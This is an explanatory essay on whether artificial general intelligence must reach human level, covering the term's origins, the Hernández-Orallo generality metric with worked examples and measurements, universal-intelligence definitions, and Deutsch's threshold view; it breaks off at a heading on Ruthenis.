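# Whether artificial general intelligence must reach human level

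## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones its builders did not anticipate. Most definitions add that it must do so about as well as people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) describe one common definition as an AI that can do everything a human can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a higher standard in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) treats this wording as the most explicit example of a definition based on economic value.

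Some writers object to the added condition. They argue that a machine could be generally intelligent if it copes with many kinds of task, even if it does so less well than a person. Several point to animals. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, yet it can find flowers in unfamiliar country and get home again. A few also claim that once a machine has this modest general intelligence, reaching human level is mostly engineering.

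The dispute is partly over the meaning of a word, but it also affects forecasts. If AGI must reach human level, asking when it will arrive means asking when AI will match people. Under the other definition, the question is about a general system that could arrive much earlier. If the remaining distance to human level is mostly engineering, the arrival of a weak general system would be a warning that a strong one is close.

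### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on arms races by the physicist Mark Gubrud. He argued that self-replicating factories and automated military production would tempt rival powers to strike first. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could reason with general knowledge and take the place of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. His examples include managing a mine and planning a battle. His definition did not require the machine to be conscious or to resemble a brain inside.

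That definition plainly includes human parity, but it describes "advanced" AGI, and Gubrud did not explain what a less advanced AGI would be. The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) notes that he combined a requirement about process (matching the brain's complexity) with one about what the system can do. A general mind on the scale of an insect's would meet neither requirement.

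AI researchers took no notice, and the term came to them from another source. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI". In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls that the title seemed too edgy, since specialised AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

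Goertzel thought "artificial general intelligence" lacked pizazz but adopted it anyway. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he explains that he mostly objected to the alternative, "strong AI". That phrase implies that everything else is "weak", which seemed a poor description of a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether computers have minds. He also liked the echo of the g factor, the statistical factor psychologists use to summarise how far people who do well on one cognitive test do well on others. Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's book in 2005, by Goertzel's dating. In it they "christen" a body of work that had no name, and a conference series that began in 2006 spread the term.

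Quotations from that time can support either the view that the term originally meant human parity or the view that it originally meant breadth. Goertzel describes the book as being about AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond". But the book's definition, which the compilation *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* reproduces, does not mention people. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, competence at many sorts of hard problem in many settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system knew nothing about when it was built. In the same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described "strong" AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence.

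Both meanings are still in use. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, lists four current senses of the term, and only one refers to people: showing roughly the same sort of general intelligence as humans. He adopts the other three, which concern intelligence that reaches beyond a specific set of tasks, the ability to carry learning over to very different contexts, and the ability to interpret a task flexibly in the light of the wider world. He coins "human-capable AGI" for a system that can also do everything people's intelligence lets them do, so in his usage an AGI need not perform at human level. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, complains in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably and never justify it.

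### Narrow, general, capable, human-level

A narrow AI system is competent in only one domain or a few, however well it performs there. The standard example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go but can't do anything else. According to Goertzel, a practical sign of narrowness is that somebody usually has to reprogram the system when its context or goal changes even a little.

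Generality is the range of different kinds of task a system can do competently. A ten-year-old child has a lot of generality because she can fry an egg, follow a story, learn a new card game and talk a friend out of a sulk, even though she does none of these at a professional level. Generality comes in degrees, and Goertzel concedes that "general" is an awkward word for it because no real intelligence is totally general.

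*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning. It distinguishes being able to perform many tasks that evolution or a programmer fixed in advance from being able to learn whatever task comes along. This distinction matters a great deal for animals, because an animal with many instincts could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Since AGI is supposed to handle new tasks, a long list of fixed skills cannot be enough.

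Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. It can change while generality stays the same. DeepMind's earlier in-house versions of AlphaGo presumably played worse Go than the one that became famous, so they were less capable but just as narrow. Goertzel made the same distinction in a 2010 conference paper, with a formal definition that separates "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence", though whether formal measures of this kind succeed is a separate question.

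Human level means performance about equal to that of people on the tasks compared. A translation program is at human level on newspaper articles if it makes about as many serious mistakes as working translators do on the same articles. The example has to specify the translators and the articles because "human level" alone doesn't say which people or which tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of adding up different abilities, and no fixed budget of time or resources for the comparison. Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a joke in which a company unveils its AI, the AI fails at one thing after another, and the engineers explain that it is a human-level system and most humans can't do those things either.

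Even when the people and tasks used for comparison are fixed, machines are unlikely to match human performance exactly. Computers have outdone people at long multiplication for decades. Goertzel expects that by the time a system matches people in every domain, it will be far beyond them in many, so he prefers "human-capable" to "human-level". In 1997, Gubrud similarly expected AI systems to develop through unfamiliar forms and bypass human equivalence.

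Other critics object to calling human intelligence "general". Yampolskiy denies that humans are general intelligences. *The Relativity of AGI* describes human competence as an adaptation to a narrow ecological and cultural range of tasks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote the Goldfeder paper, proposed in 2022 to replace "AGI" with "human-level AI", arguing that most possible tasks are out of reach for an unaided human mind. These objections support treating generality and human level as different properties, but they also make it harder to cite insects as examples of generality, because if people are too specialised to count as general, so are bees. The argument below therefore only makes sense if generality is a matter of degree.

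### The argument in steps

Put together from its various versions, the case runs as follows.

1. Generality and capability are different properties.
2. A system can be general without being as capable as people.
3. Insects and other animals are actual cases of such systems.
4. So AGI need not be human-level.
5. Once a general system exists, bringing it up to human level is mainly a matter of engineering and training.

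Step 1 is nearly a matter of definition, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because different properties can be inseparable. For example, having three equal sides and having three equal angles are different properties, but any triangle with one has the other. Someone can therefore accept step 1 but reject step 2 by holding that generality appears only once a mind is capable enough. This threshold view, on which general intelligence is either present or absent, is the most direct threat to the argument.

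A similar but weaker objection is that generality requires some capability, so the two properties cannot be fully independent. It would be odd to call a system extremely general if it attempted every task and succeeded at none. Likewise, it seems wrong to say that a chicken has a low level of puzzle-solving ability if it would do no better on a Rubik's Cube than random turns, and probably worse. The objection is correct, but it does little to weaken the argument, because Step 2 requires only that the minimum capability needed for generality be below human level.

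Step 4, that AGI need not be human-level, can stand without the animals. It requires only a possible counterexample, and a coherent description of a weaker general mind would do. Insects are the argument's best evidence because, if they qualify, they would prove that such a mind exists.

Some researchers reject the animal cases outright. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) grants that ants are intelligent in a certain sense, since they dig complex tunnels and run a colony, but says general-purpose intelligence is what distinguishes humans from ants. Goertzel is more guarded. He says humans apparently have more general intelligence than other animals, but adds that animal psychology has no clear way to compare species, or even to tell whether cats are smarter than dogs.

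One can also reject step 4 simply by including human level in the definition of AGI, since a stipulated definition can't be refuted. But a machine that could learn a wide range of new tasks, all at a level somewhat below an average adult's, would then be neither AGI nor narrow AI, and people would need a new word for it. The definition would not affect the substantive claim, which could be restated using "general intelligence" in place of "AGI".

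Step 5 is a different sort of claim from the others, and it does not follow from step 4. The possibility of a weak general system does not show how hard it would be to strengthen one. Step 5 also requires the premise that the mechanism that makes the small system general keeps working as the system grows. Many mechanisms do not keep working at larger sizes. For example, insects take in oxygen through fine air tubes, which serve a small body well but could not supply enough oxygen to a cow.

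The most optimistic form of step 5 is that an engineer who reproduced a bee's ability to generalise would have solved the central problem, and that motor control, goals and even language would come later and more easily. It is reasonable to infer that bees must generalise, because their brains are too small to store a separate representation of every object and scene they might meet. But this form of step 5 also assumes that whatever lets a bee recognise a flower from a new angle also lets a person follow an argument, and the bee's small brain is no evidence for that.

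### Where its defenders disagree

The case for separating AGI from human level has two main versions. Their defenders agree about step 4 but nearly contradict each other about step 3.

One account defines "general intelligence" as whatever lets people learn an enormous variety of things for which they have no instinct. Chimpanzees have far less of it, even though they share most of their DNA with people and the human brain is only about three times as large as theirs. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers to build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

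Defenders of this version deny that it implies AGI must be at least human-level. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, but evolution also equipped them to run, throw stones and outwit one another, and a mind has no obvious need for those talents to learn widely. A machine without them might be much more general than a chimpanzee and still weaker overall than a person. Unlike a person with a disability, it would be a kind of mind nobody has met. This weak general mind is only hypothetical, and the bee is an example of a mind that lacks general intelligence.

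The other version, from 2022, treats intelligence and generality as independent axes, so almost any combination can occur ("intelligence" here means roughly what capability means above). On this view, chimpanzees are less intelligent than people but not much less general. The same goes for most animals, and insects are the extreme case, with fairly high generality and very low intelligence. The reason offered is evolutionary. AlphaGo only had to deal with a board game, but animals have to deal with the real world, and hundreds of millions of years of changing conditions and competition should have weeded out narrow specialists.

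That reason looks too strong. Koalas live almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves, and natural selection has not eliminated them. The version's defenders also concede that only humans accumulate knowledge over generations through language, and if this amounts to a jump to a higher level of generality, then people differ from other animals in more than intelligence after all.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two meanings of generality above. People who start from the chimpanzee count the fields a mind can learn without an instinct for them, while people who start from the insect count the kinds of situations an animal can cope with, whether by instinct or learning. A bee scores very differently on these two measures, and experiments on what bees can learn are evidence about the first far more than the second.

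The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the converse possibility that human-level performance may not require generality. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes machines that match humans in general intelligence as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. But *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, interprets him as denying that a machine needs general intelligence to reach or pass human level, and as leaving open what structure of abilities would be enough. A survey of experts that he ran with Vincent Müller fits this interpretation, because they asked only about results: whether machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

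A thousand separate programs, one for each trade, could in principle pass the test. Whether they would do so without generality depends on what "generality" means. Their combined competence would be very broad, but they would have no way to learn another trade.

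## Measuring how general a system is apart from how capable it is

A test that only counts right answers does not separate generality from capability. Two pupils can each get 60 per cent in a school exam, one by answering the easier questions in every subject and the other by answering everything in mathematics and physics and leaving history blank. If a total score were the best available measure, the first step of the argument, that generality and capability are different properties, would be true but of little use.

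The most developed attempt to measure generality separately from capability comes from Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Every agent (any person, animal or program that attempts tasks) has limited resources and so must fail at something, which makes it unreasonable to call an agent general only if it never fails. They call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

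People regard a pocket calculator as general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) point out in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that nobody would say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. Both calculators fail on infinitely many multiplications, but the ordinary one fails only on hard ones.

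An agent whose scores vary less from task to task is not necessarily more general, so variance is a simpler but unreliable measure of generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first agent's scores have a variance of 0.016 and the second's 0.203, so the first appears more general. But each task combines four smaller items, and sorting these by subject and difficulty shows that the second is more general. The first agent fails every item in one of the four subjects. The second does well on easy items and badly on hard ones, and its scores vary only because some tasks contain harder items than others.

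### The formula and a worked example

The method needs a difficulty, h, for every task. For each difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the agent solves. Plotted against h, it gives a curve that usually falls from left to right. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh

To find out where along the scale the successes lie, the next quantity weights each success by its difficulty:

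M = ∫hψ(h)dh

For a given capability, M is smallest when the agent solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond. In that case M is exactly Ψ²/2. The spread measures how far the agent departs from this ideal, and generality is the reciprocal of spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), generality = 1/S

Take a set of tasks with difficulties running evenly from 0 to 6, and four agents.

| Agent | What it solves | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
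|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | Everything up to difficulty 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Coin-tosser | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Top-heavy agent | Only the tasks from 3 to 6 | 3 | 13.5 | 4.24 | 0.24 |
| Beginner | Everything up to difficulty 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Infinite |

For the coin-tosser, ψ(h) is ½ for every h, so the area is ½ × 6 = 3. M is ½ × 18 = 9, and the spread is √(18 − 9) = 3. The all-rounder, the coin-tosser and the top-heavy agent solve the same number of tasks, so an exam total would not distinguish them.

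The beginner is the most important case for the argument because it has a third of the all-rounder's capability but the same generality, which is the highest possible. If an ordinary person's curve dropped at 3, the beginner would be a numerical example of a general intelligence below human level. Moving an agent's limit up the scale, from 1 to 3 or from 3 to 300, raises its capability without changing its spread, so human level has no special place in the mathematics. In *I.G*, a working report that preceded the 2021 paper, Hernández-Orallo (2018) shares Yampolskiy's complaint that people treat "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms.

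The example also suggests why weak general agents might be common. If a task's difficulty is the effort it takes, M measures the total effort behind an agent's successes. The top-heavy agent needs three times as much effort as the all-rounder for the same number of successes. An animal or program that can put in only a little effort should therefore cover the easy tasks first, provided that easy and hard tasks come up equally often and are equally rewarding. Where these conditions don't hold, Hernández-Orallo accepts that specialising in a frequent hard task can make sense.

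None of this refutes the threshold view, because its defenders can accept everything in the table and reply that no real mind has a curve like the beginner's.

### Evenness and breadth

The formula can rate an agent as less general than one it outperforms in every kind of task. When a curve starts at 1 and only falls, an agent's capability is the average of its limits in the different kinds of task, and its spread is the standard deviation of those limits. (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for limits that follow a bell curve.) Suppose a fifth agent, an expert, has a limit of 4 in half the kinds of task and 6 in the other half. Its capability is 5 and its spread is 1, so its generality is 1. That is lower than the beginner's generality, even though the expert can do everything the beginner can do and much more in every subject.

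The formula measures the evenness of an agent's abilities, which is part of what people mean by generality. But most people would not call a woman who is good at everything less general because she is also a superb violinist.

The formula does not include the other part, how many kinds of task the agent can handle. That depends on which tasks the experimenter includes. A pocket calculator has nearly perfect generality if the test consists of multiplications. On one set of simple reward-based exercises, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that basic learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. This result applies only to those exercises and gives no reason to think that the programs could handle a wider range of things than people can.

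Other frameworks try to grade breadth. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), *Levels of AGI* grades generality by the minimum performance a system reaches across tasks, while a 2025 scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grades it by the number and diversity of tasks the system masters. Their scale runs from a single specialty, such as one game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks. This measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general", but it still depends on capability, because somebody has to decide how well an agent must do a task to have mastered it.

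Even the separation that the 2021 formula achieves is easy to lose. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI evaluation should rest on generality instead of intelligence, and they cite the 2021 metric. But the formula they print measures how widely an agent's successes scatter around their own average difficulty. By this formula, the all-rounder's generality is 0.67 and the beginner's is 3.46, so an agent scores as more general simply by being weaker.

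### What the measurements found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their metric to people, other primates, rats and machines. They rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1 so that they could compare tests with different difficulty scales. An agent scores 1 if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it, 0 if its success is unrelated to difficulty, and −1 if it solves only the hardest tasks. The all-rounder and the beginner therefore both score 1, the coin-tosser 0 and the top-heavy agent −1. The table gives eight of their thirteen results.

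| Test | Subjects | Mean generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Sorting flowers, difficulty by similarity | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Sorting flowers, difficulty by tree depth | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
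| Physical cognition | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The letter series gives the clearest case of capability without generality. The subjects had to predict or fill in letters in a sequence, and the researchers calculated each sequence's difficulty from the length and running time of the programs that could produce it. Two simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that followed such progressions and missed easy series that followed other patterns. The people on their own averaged 0.45.

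The rats had to tell a new odour from one they had already encountered, with up to 72 odours to remember. Their accuracy hardly depended on the number of odours, which is why their mean generality was only 0.28. If working memory has a fixed capacity, as researchers often assume, a rat should instead be nearly perfect up to its limit and then fail. The low figure mainly shows that the number of odours is a poor predictor of when a rat will make a mistake. It doesn't show that rats are narrow, because a rat that was right nine times out of ten, however many odours it had encountered, would score 0.

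The primate battery's much higher score of 0.91 comes from a different procedure. The researchers had no independent measure of how difficult these tasks were, so they turned each score into a series of hurdles placed at successive quantiles of a reference distribution. An animal that clears the hurdle at the 80th percentile has also cleared the one at the 60th, so the curve has to fall for any animal. Even an animal whose standings were spread evenly across the distribution would score roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The orangutans' 0.74 came from a similar procedure based on ranks. The gap between the rats and the primates is therefore not evidence that primates are more general.

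In twelve of the thirteen results, the correlation between generality and capability lay between −0.32 and 0.32, so the researchers could infer little about how general an agent was from how capable it was.

Object recognition is the exception, with a correlation of 0.92 between generality and capability. A distorted picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the subject then chose which of two clear pictures matched it. People had the highest generality and the highest capability. People and macaques were also consistently good at the easiest pictures, while none of the six neural networks were. But the correlation is based on only eight groups (people, macaques and the six networks), with pooled results and a narrow range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experiment's design alone may have produced the correlation.

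In a simulation for his 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo generated 200 agents with random results and found no correlation between generality and capability (−0.01). When he kept only the agents that were fairly capable and used effort sparingly, the correlation rose to 0.62. Evolution selects for capability and for saving effort, so generality and capability could go together in animals even though neither requires the other.

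### Definitions that use a single number

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence puts generality and capability into one score. Shane Legg, who proposed the term AGI to Goertzel, published it with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent acts in an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer could in principle simulate, and collects rewards that add up to at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

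Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

This definition favours breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations. The program takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it picks up a little reward almost everywhere, so it ranks above Deep Blue. Human level plays no part in the definition. *Universal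 Intelligence* raises the possibility that people would not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

A single weighted sum of rewards cannot show how an agent's performance varies across environments. An agent that gets a reward of 0.2 in every environment has the same score as one that gets 1 in environments with a fifth of the total weight and 0 in the rest. Sorting the environments by weight would not reveal the difference, because the weights depend on complexity, which is not the same as difficulty. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a very complex environment where no agent can fail, because every action brings the maximum reward.

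The weights have drawn other criticism. Hernández-Orallo objects that a few simple tasks carry most of the total weight. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed exactly, so nobody can calculate an agent's true score.

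Plain averages have the same weakness as the sum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that averaging an AI system's abilities conceals how unbalanced they are, and proposes a series of stricter averages in which strengths make up less and less for weaknesses. Plotting these averages gives a curve that real progress towards AGI would make both flatter and higher. Flatness is close to what Hernández-Orallo calls generality, and height to capability, so the two have to be separated again before the result means much.

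Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, has suggested that what people commonly call intelligence is generality multiplied by capability. This would explain why a superb Go program doesn't strike many people as intelligent, since its generality is so low that the product is small.

Barnett's suggestion also clears up a confusion. The claim that intelligence is independent of generality may well be right if "intelligence" means capability, but it is wrong if "intelligence" means the product of capability and generality, because raising either factor raises the product. But the product hides as much as the sum does. On scales from 0 to 10, a specialist with a capability of 9 and a generality of 1 gets the same score as an all-rounder with 3 for each. The product would not work at all with the 2021 formula's raw numbers, because the beginner's infinite generality would make the beginner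 infinitely intelligent.

### Trivial generality

That infinity reflects the metric's most serious problem, which is that an agent can be rated maximally general when it can do almost nothing. The beginner can do everything up to difficulty 1, but an agent that could do everything up to 0.01 and nothing else would also have zero spread and maximal generality. An agent that never succeeds at anything has a capability of 0 and an M of 0, so its spread is also 0 and the formula rates it as perfectly general. The rescaled version leaves that agent's score undefined, but it still gives the highest score to an agent that can do only the most trivial tasks.

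In the letter-series experiment, several programs gave the same letter as their answer to every question. They had very little capability, and nearly all had low generality too. The program that always answered "a" had somewhat higher generality, because "a" was the solution to a few of the easy series.

Hernández-Orallo described this problem himself in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (2019), two years before the metric appeared in its final form. If being general means having similar success at everything, he wrote, then an agent that is "calamitous for all tasks" is completely general. He answered that the interesting agents lie between the perfect and the calamitous, especially those that are reasonably good at everything without being the best at anything. The 2021 paper in effect offers another answer by always reporting capability alongside generality, so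 readers can see that a device with maximal generality and a capability of 0.01 performs poorly.

The formula is good enough for measuring generality. A definition of artificial general intelligence also needs a minimum capability, which the formula doesn't supply, to exclude things like the brick.

A calculation in the 2018 report suggests where the minimum capability might lie. Suppose a task of difficulty h has a solution h bits long. There are 2^h possible solutions of that length, so an agent that never learns and only stores a ready-made answer to everything up to capability Ψ needs at least (Ψ − 1)2^(Ψ+1) + 2 bits of memory. That is about two kilobytes for a capability of 10, nearly eight gigabytes for 30, and about fourteen million gigabytes for 50. A list of fixed answers can therefore give an agent perfect generality only at low capability, and beyond that the agent has to work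 solutions out. One could set the minimum at the point where a list becomes impractical. The calculation doesn't establish where that point lies for real tasks, but it defines the point by memory alone, without comparing the agent with people.

### Who decides what is difficult

The flower-sorting results depend heavily on how difficulty is measured. All 419 programs had to assign the same 150 irises to three species. The researchers analyzed the same answers using two ratings of each flower's difficulty. The first was how many of its ten most similar flowers belonged to a different species, and the second was how many steps a decision tree needed to classify it. The more capable programs tended to be less general under the first rating but slightly more general under the second. Even the program ranked most capable was different, changing from a neural network to a much simpler statistical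 method.

Stretching or squeezing the difficulty scale, for instance by taking logarithms, changes an agent's capability, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges. But an agent that solves every task up to a limit and none beyond it still does so on the new scale, so the all-rounder and the beginner remain perfectly general and the argument holds. Changing the order of the tasks, however, does undermine the argument.

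People tend to order tasks by how hard humans find them, which is risky when measuring other kinds of mind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious, and that such failures do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. If tasks are ranked by human difficulty, a machine that proved difficult theorems but failed at a child's riddle would look like the top-heavy agent and get a very low generality score. The score would be low partly because the tasks that are easy for the machine differ from those that are easy for people.

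Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore recommend basing difficulty on the task itself wherever possible, such as the number of things to remember, the amount of distortion in a picture or the computation a solution requires. They also want each test to cover a wide enough range of difficulty that every agent succeeds at the easiest tasks and fails at the hardest. Hernández-Orallo hopes that a universal scale of difficulty is possible. In theory, one can define a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that solves it, and by a well-known theorem, switching to a different programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed amount.

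Hernández-Orallo notes that the choice of language matters more for systems with very limited capability, which are the agents at issue here. A shift of five units makes little difference for an agent with a capability of 100, but it could outweigh the entire capability of an agent at 3. How general a weak system looks therefore depends more on the experimenter's choices than how general a strong one looks.

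### Skills and the ability to learn them

All the experiments in the 2021 paper measured what the subjects could already do, but AGI is supposed to handle new tasks as well. The formula also doesn't account for how an agent gets its results, so the thousand single-trade programs mentioned earlier, with a switch to choose among them, could score as highly as one mind that had learned every trade itself.

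François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI tests in general can mistake the developers' work for the system's ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a chess program's skill may only show that its programmers were intelligent. Testing many tasks doesn't solve the problem if the developers know the tasks in advance, since they can prepare the system for each one. Chollet wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

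In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks required it to go beyond that experience. If two players with the same background knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game, the one who plays better after twenty hands is more intelligent by this definition. A player who needed ten thousand hands to reach the same standard would have equal skill but less intelligence.

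Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reply that their metric could also apply to learning. The tasks would then be learning tasks, whose difficulty would depend on how much exploration and instruction the learner gets. They concede that this is harder because skills build on one another. An animal has to recognise food before it can learn to find it, so a network of dependencies would have to replace the single scale of difficulty. They describe working this out as a research programme for years to come.

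Hernández-Orallo also advises people who want to build general AI to test it first on a wide range of simple tasks, and to make the tasks harder only once it shows some general competence. He observes that researchers who take on a famous hard problem usually end up with a very specialised system.

Generality and capability remain distinct when we measure learning instead of skills. Chollet distinguishes a system's scope (the tasks it can learn to do well enough) from its potential (how good it can eventually become at each one), and both from how efficiently it learns. In these terms, a weak general intelligence would have a wide scope and low potential.

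In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the range of human experience. This definition takes its range of tasks from people, but it doesn't obviously require people's level of skill. The requirement that a system do tasks "well enough" matters more, because it needs a pass mark for every task, and Chollet calls the pass mark subjective. Suppose a machine could learn anything a person can, but only to the standard of a ten-year-old. It would have almost no scope if the pass mark were a competent adult's performance, but nearly the full human range if the pass mark were a ten-year-old's.

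## Whether general intelligence begins at a threshold

On the threshold view, a mind without general intelligence is only a collection of special skills, no matter how many it has. A honeybee would then be like a Swiss army knife, which gets more useful with each added blade but can never make a new tool.

If the threshold is as high as human level, step 2 of the argument is false. The physicist David Deutsch and the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis have each developed a version of the threshold view.

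### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, who can come to understand anything that has an explanation. He thinks humans acquired this ability in one jump, and he expects AI to arrive the same way, starting from something much less powerful. He does not think a chatbot gets any closer to this by imitating people better.

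Half of David Deutsch's case is about hardware. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says that a human brain can run any computer program, limited only by speed and memory, and that people can overcome those limits by adding machines. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suspects that some truths are as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch answers that more hardware would remove any obstacle of speed or memory. To claim that there is any other kind of obstacle is to claim that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers an appeal to the supernatural.

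The other half is about software, and here Deutsch separates people from animals. Patel describes a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. The cat seems to have formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch attributes the jump to a very sophisticated inborn program, and compares the cat to a wolf running through a forest, which also meets a pattern of trees that no wolf has met before. The same program would make another wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances, so he sees no creativity in it. Telling a frightening story about a wolf takes far less programming than being a wolf, but he thinks only a creative mind can do it.

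This reply is hard to test, because Deutsch can attribute anything new a cat does to a program more sophisticated than people thought. He also judges people's failures more leniently than animals' failures. Patel points out that more than a fifth of American adults fall into the lowest band of a national literacy survey, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says they could if they acquired the right knowledge and culture. But if missing knowledge can explain why a person with a universal mind fails a simple test, an animal's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks a universal mind.

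### What the analogy with computers proves

Deutsch's model for the jump is the universal computer. A mechanical adding machine can only add. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. He showed that one such machine, with the right instructions on its tape, can do the work of all the others. Engineers can make computers faster, but as far as anyone knows, they can't build one that computes anything a universal computer can't.

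The analogy shows that a machine can suddenly become able to do many more things when it gains the right part. It doesn't show that understanding works the same way, and even computing has intermediate steps. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long formulas. If it gains a stack, a memory in which it can reach only the newest item, it can check the brackets but still can't do everything a universal machine can.

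The threshold for universality is also very low. A system called Rule 110 can be described as a long row of lamps that all update together. A lamp that is off comes on if the lamp to its right is on, and a lamp that is on goes off only if both its neighbours are on. Matthew Cook proved that this system can carry out any computation, given the right starting pattern. It would be impractical even for household accounts, because the pattern would be enormous and very hard to find, and the answer would take a very long time to appear.

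Universality therefore doesn't imply competence, as AI researchers learned early. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun recalls the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program by Newell and Simon that could in principle solve any problem whose possible answers it could search through and check. In practice, there are usually too many answers to search. For example, a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from.

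Strictly, no brain or laptop is universal, because each has a finite memory. Deutsch extends that memory with pencil and paper, but critics object that the understanding might then belong to the person and the paper together, or to nobody. A clerk with a big enough notebook could work through a calculation step by step without knowing what it was about. Deutsch himself separates being able to run any program from being able to explain anything, which also requires the right software. In his essay *Creative blocks*, he says the function that distinguishes human brains is qualitatively different from all others. But nobody has written that software, so nobody can show that it has no simpler versions.

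Deutsch's view of apes gives some support to the case for sub-human AGI. He tells Patel that an ape's brain could in principle run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons, even though it has much less memory. He thinks the experiment would be highly immoral because it would put a person in deficient hardware. That person would be a universal explainer but would do worse than other people on problems that needed more memory than an ape has. So his theory requires a general intelligence to have the same range as people, but not the same performance.

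### Ruthenis's self-extending mind

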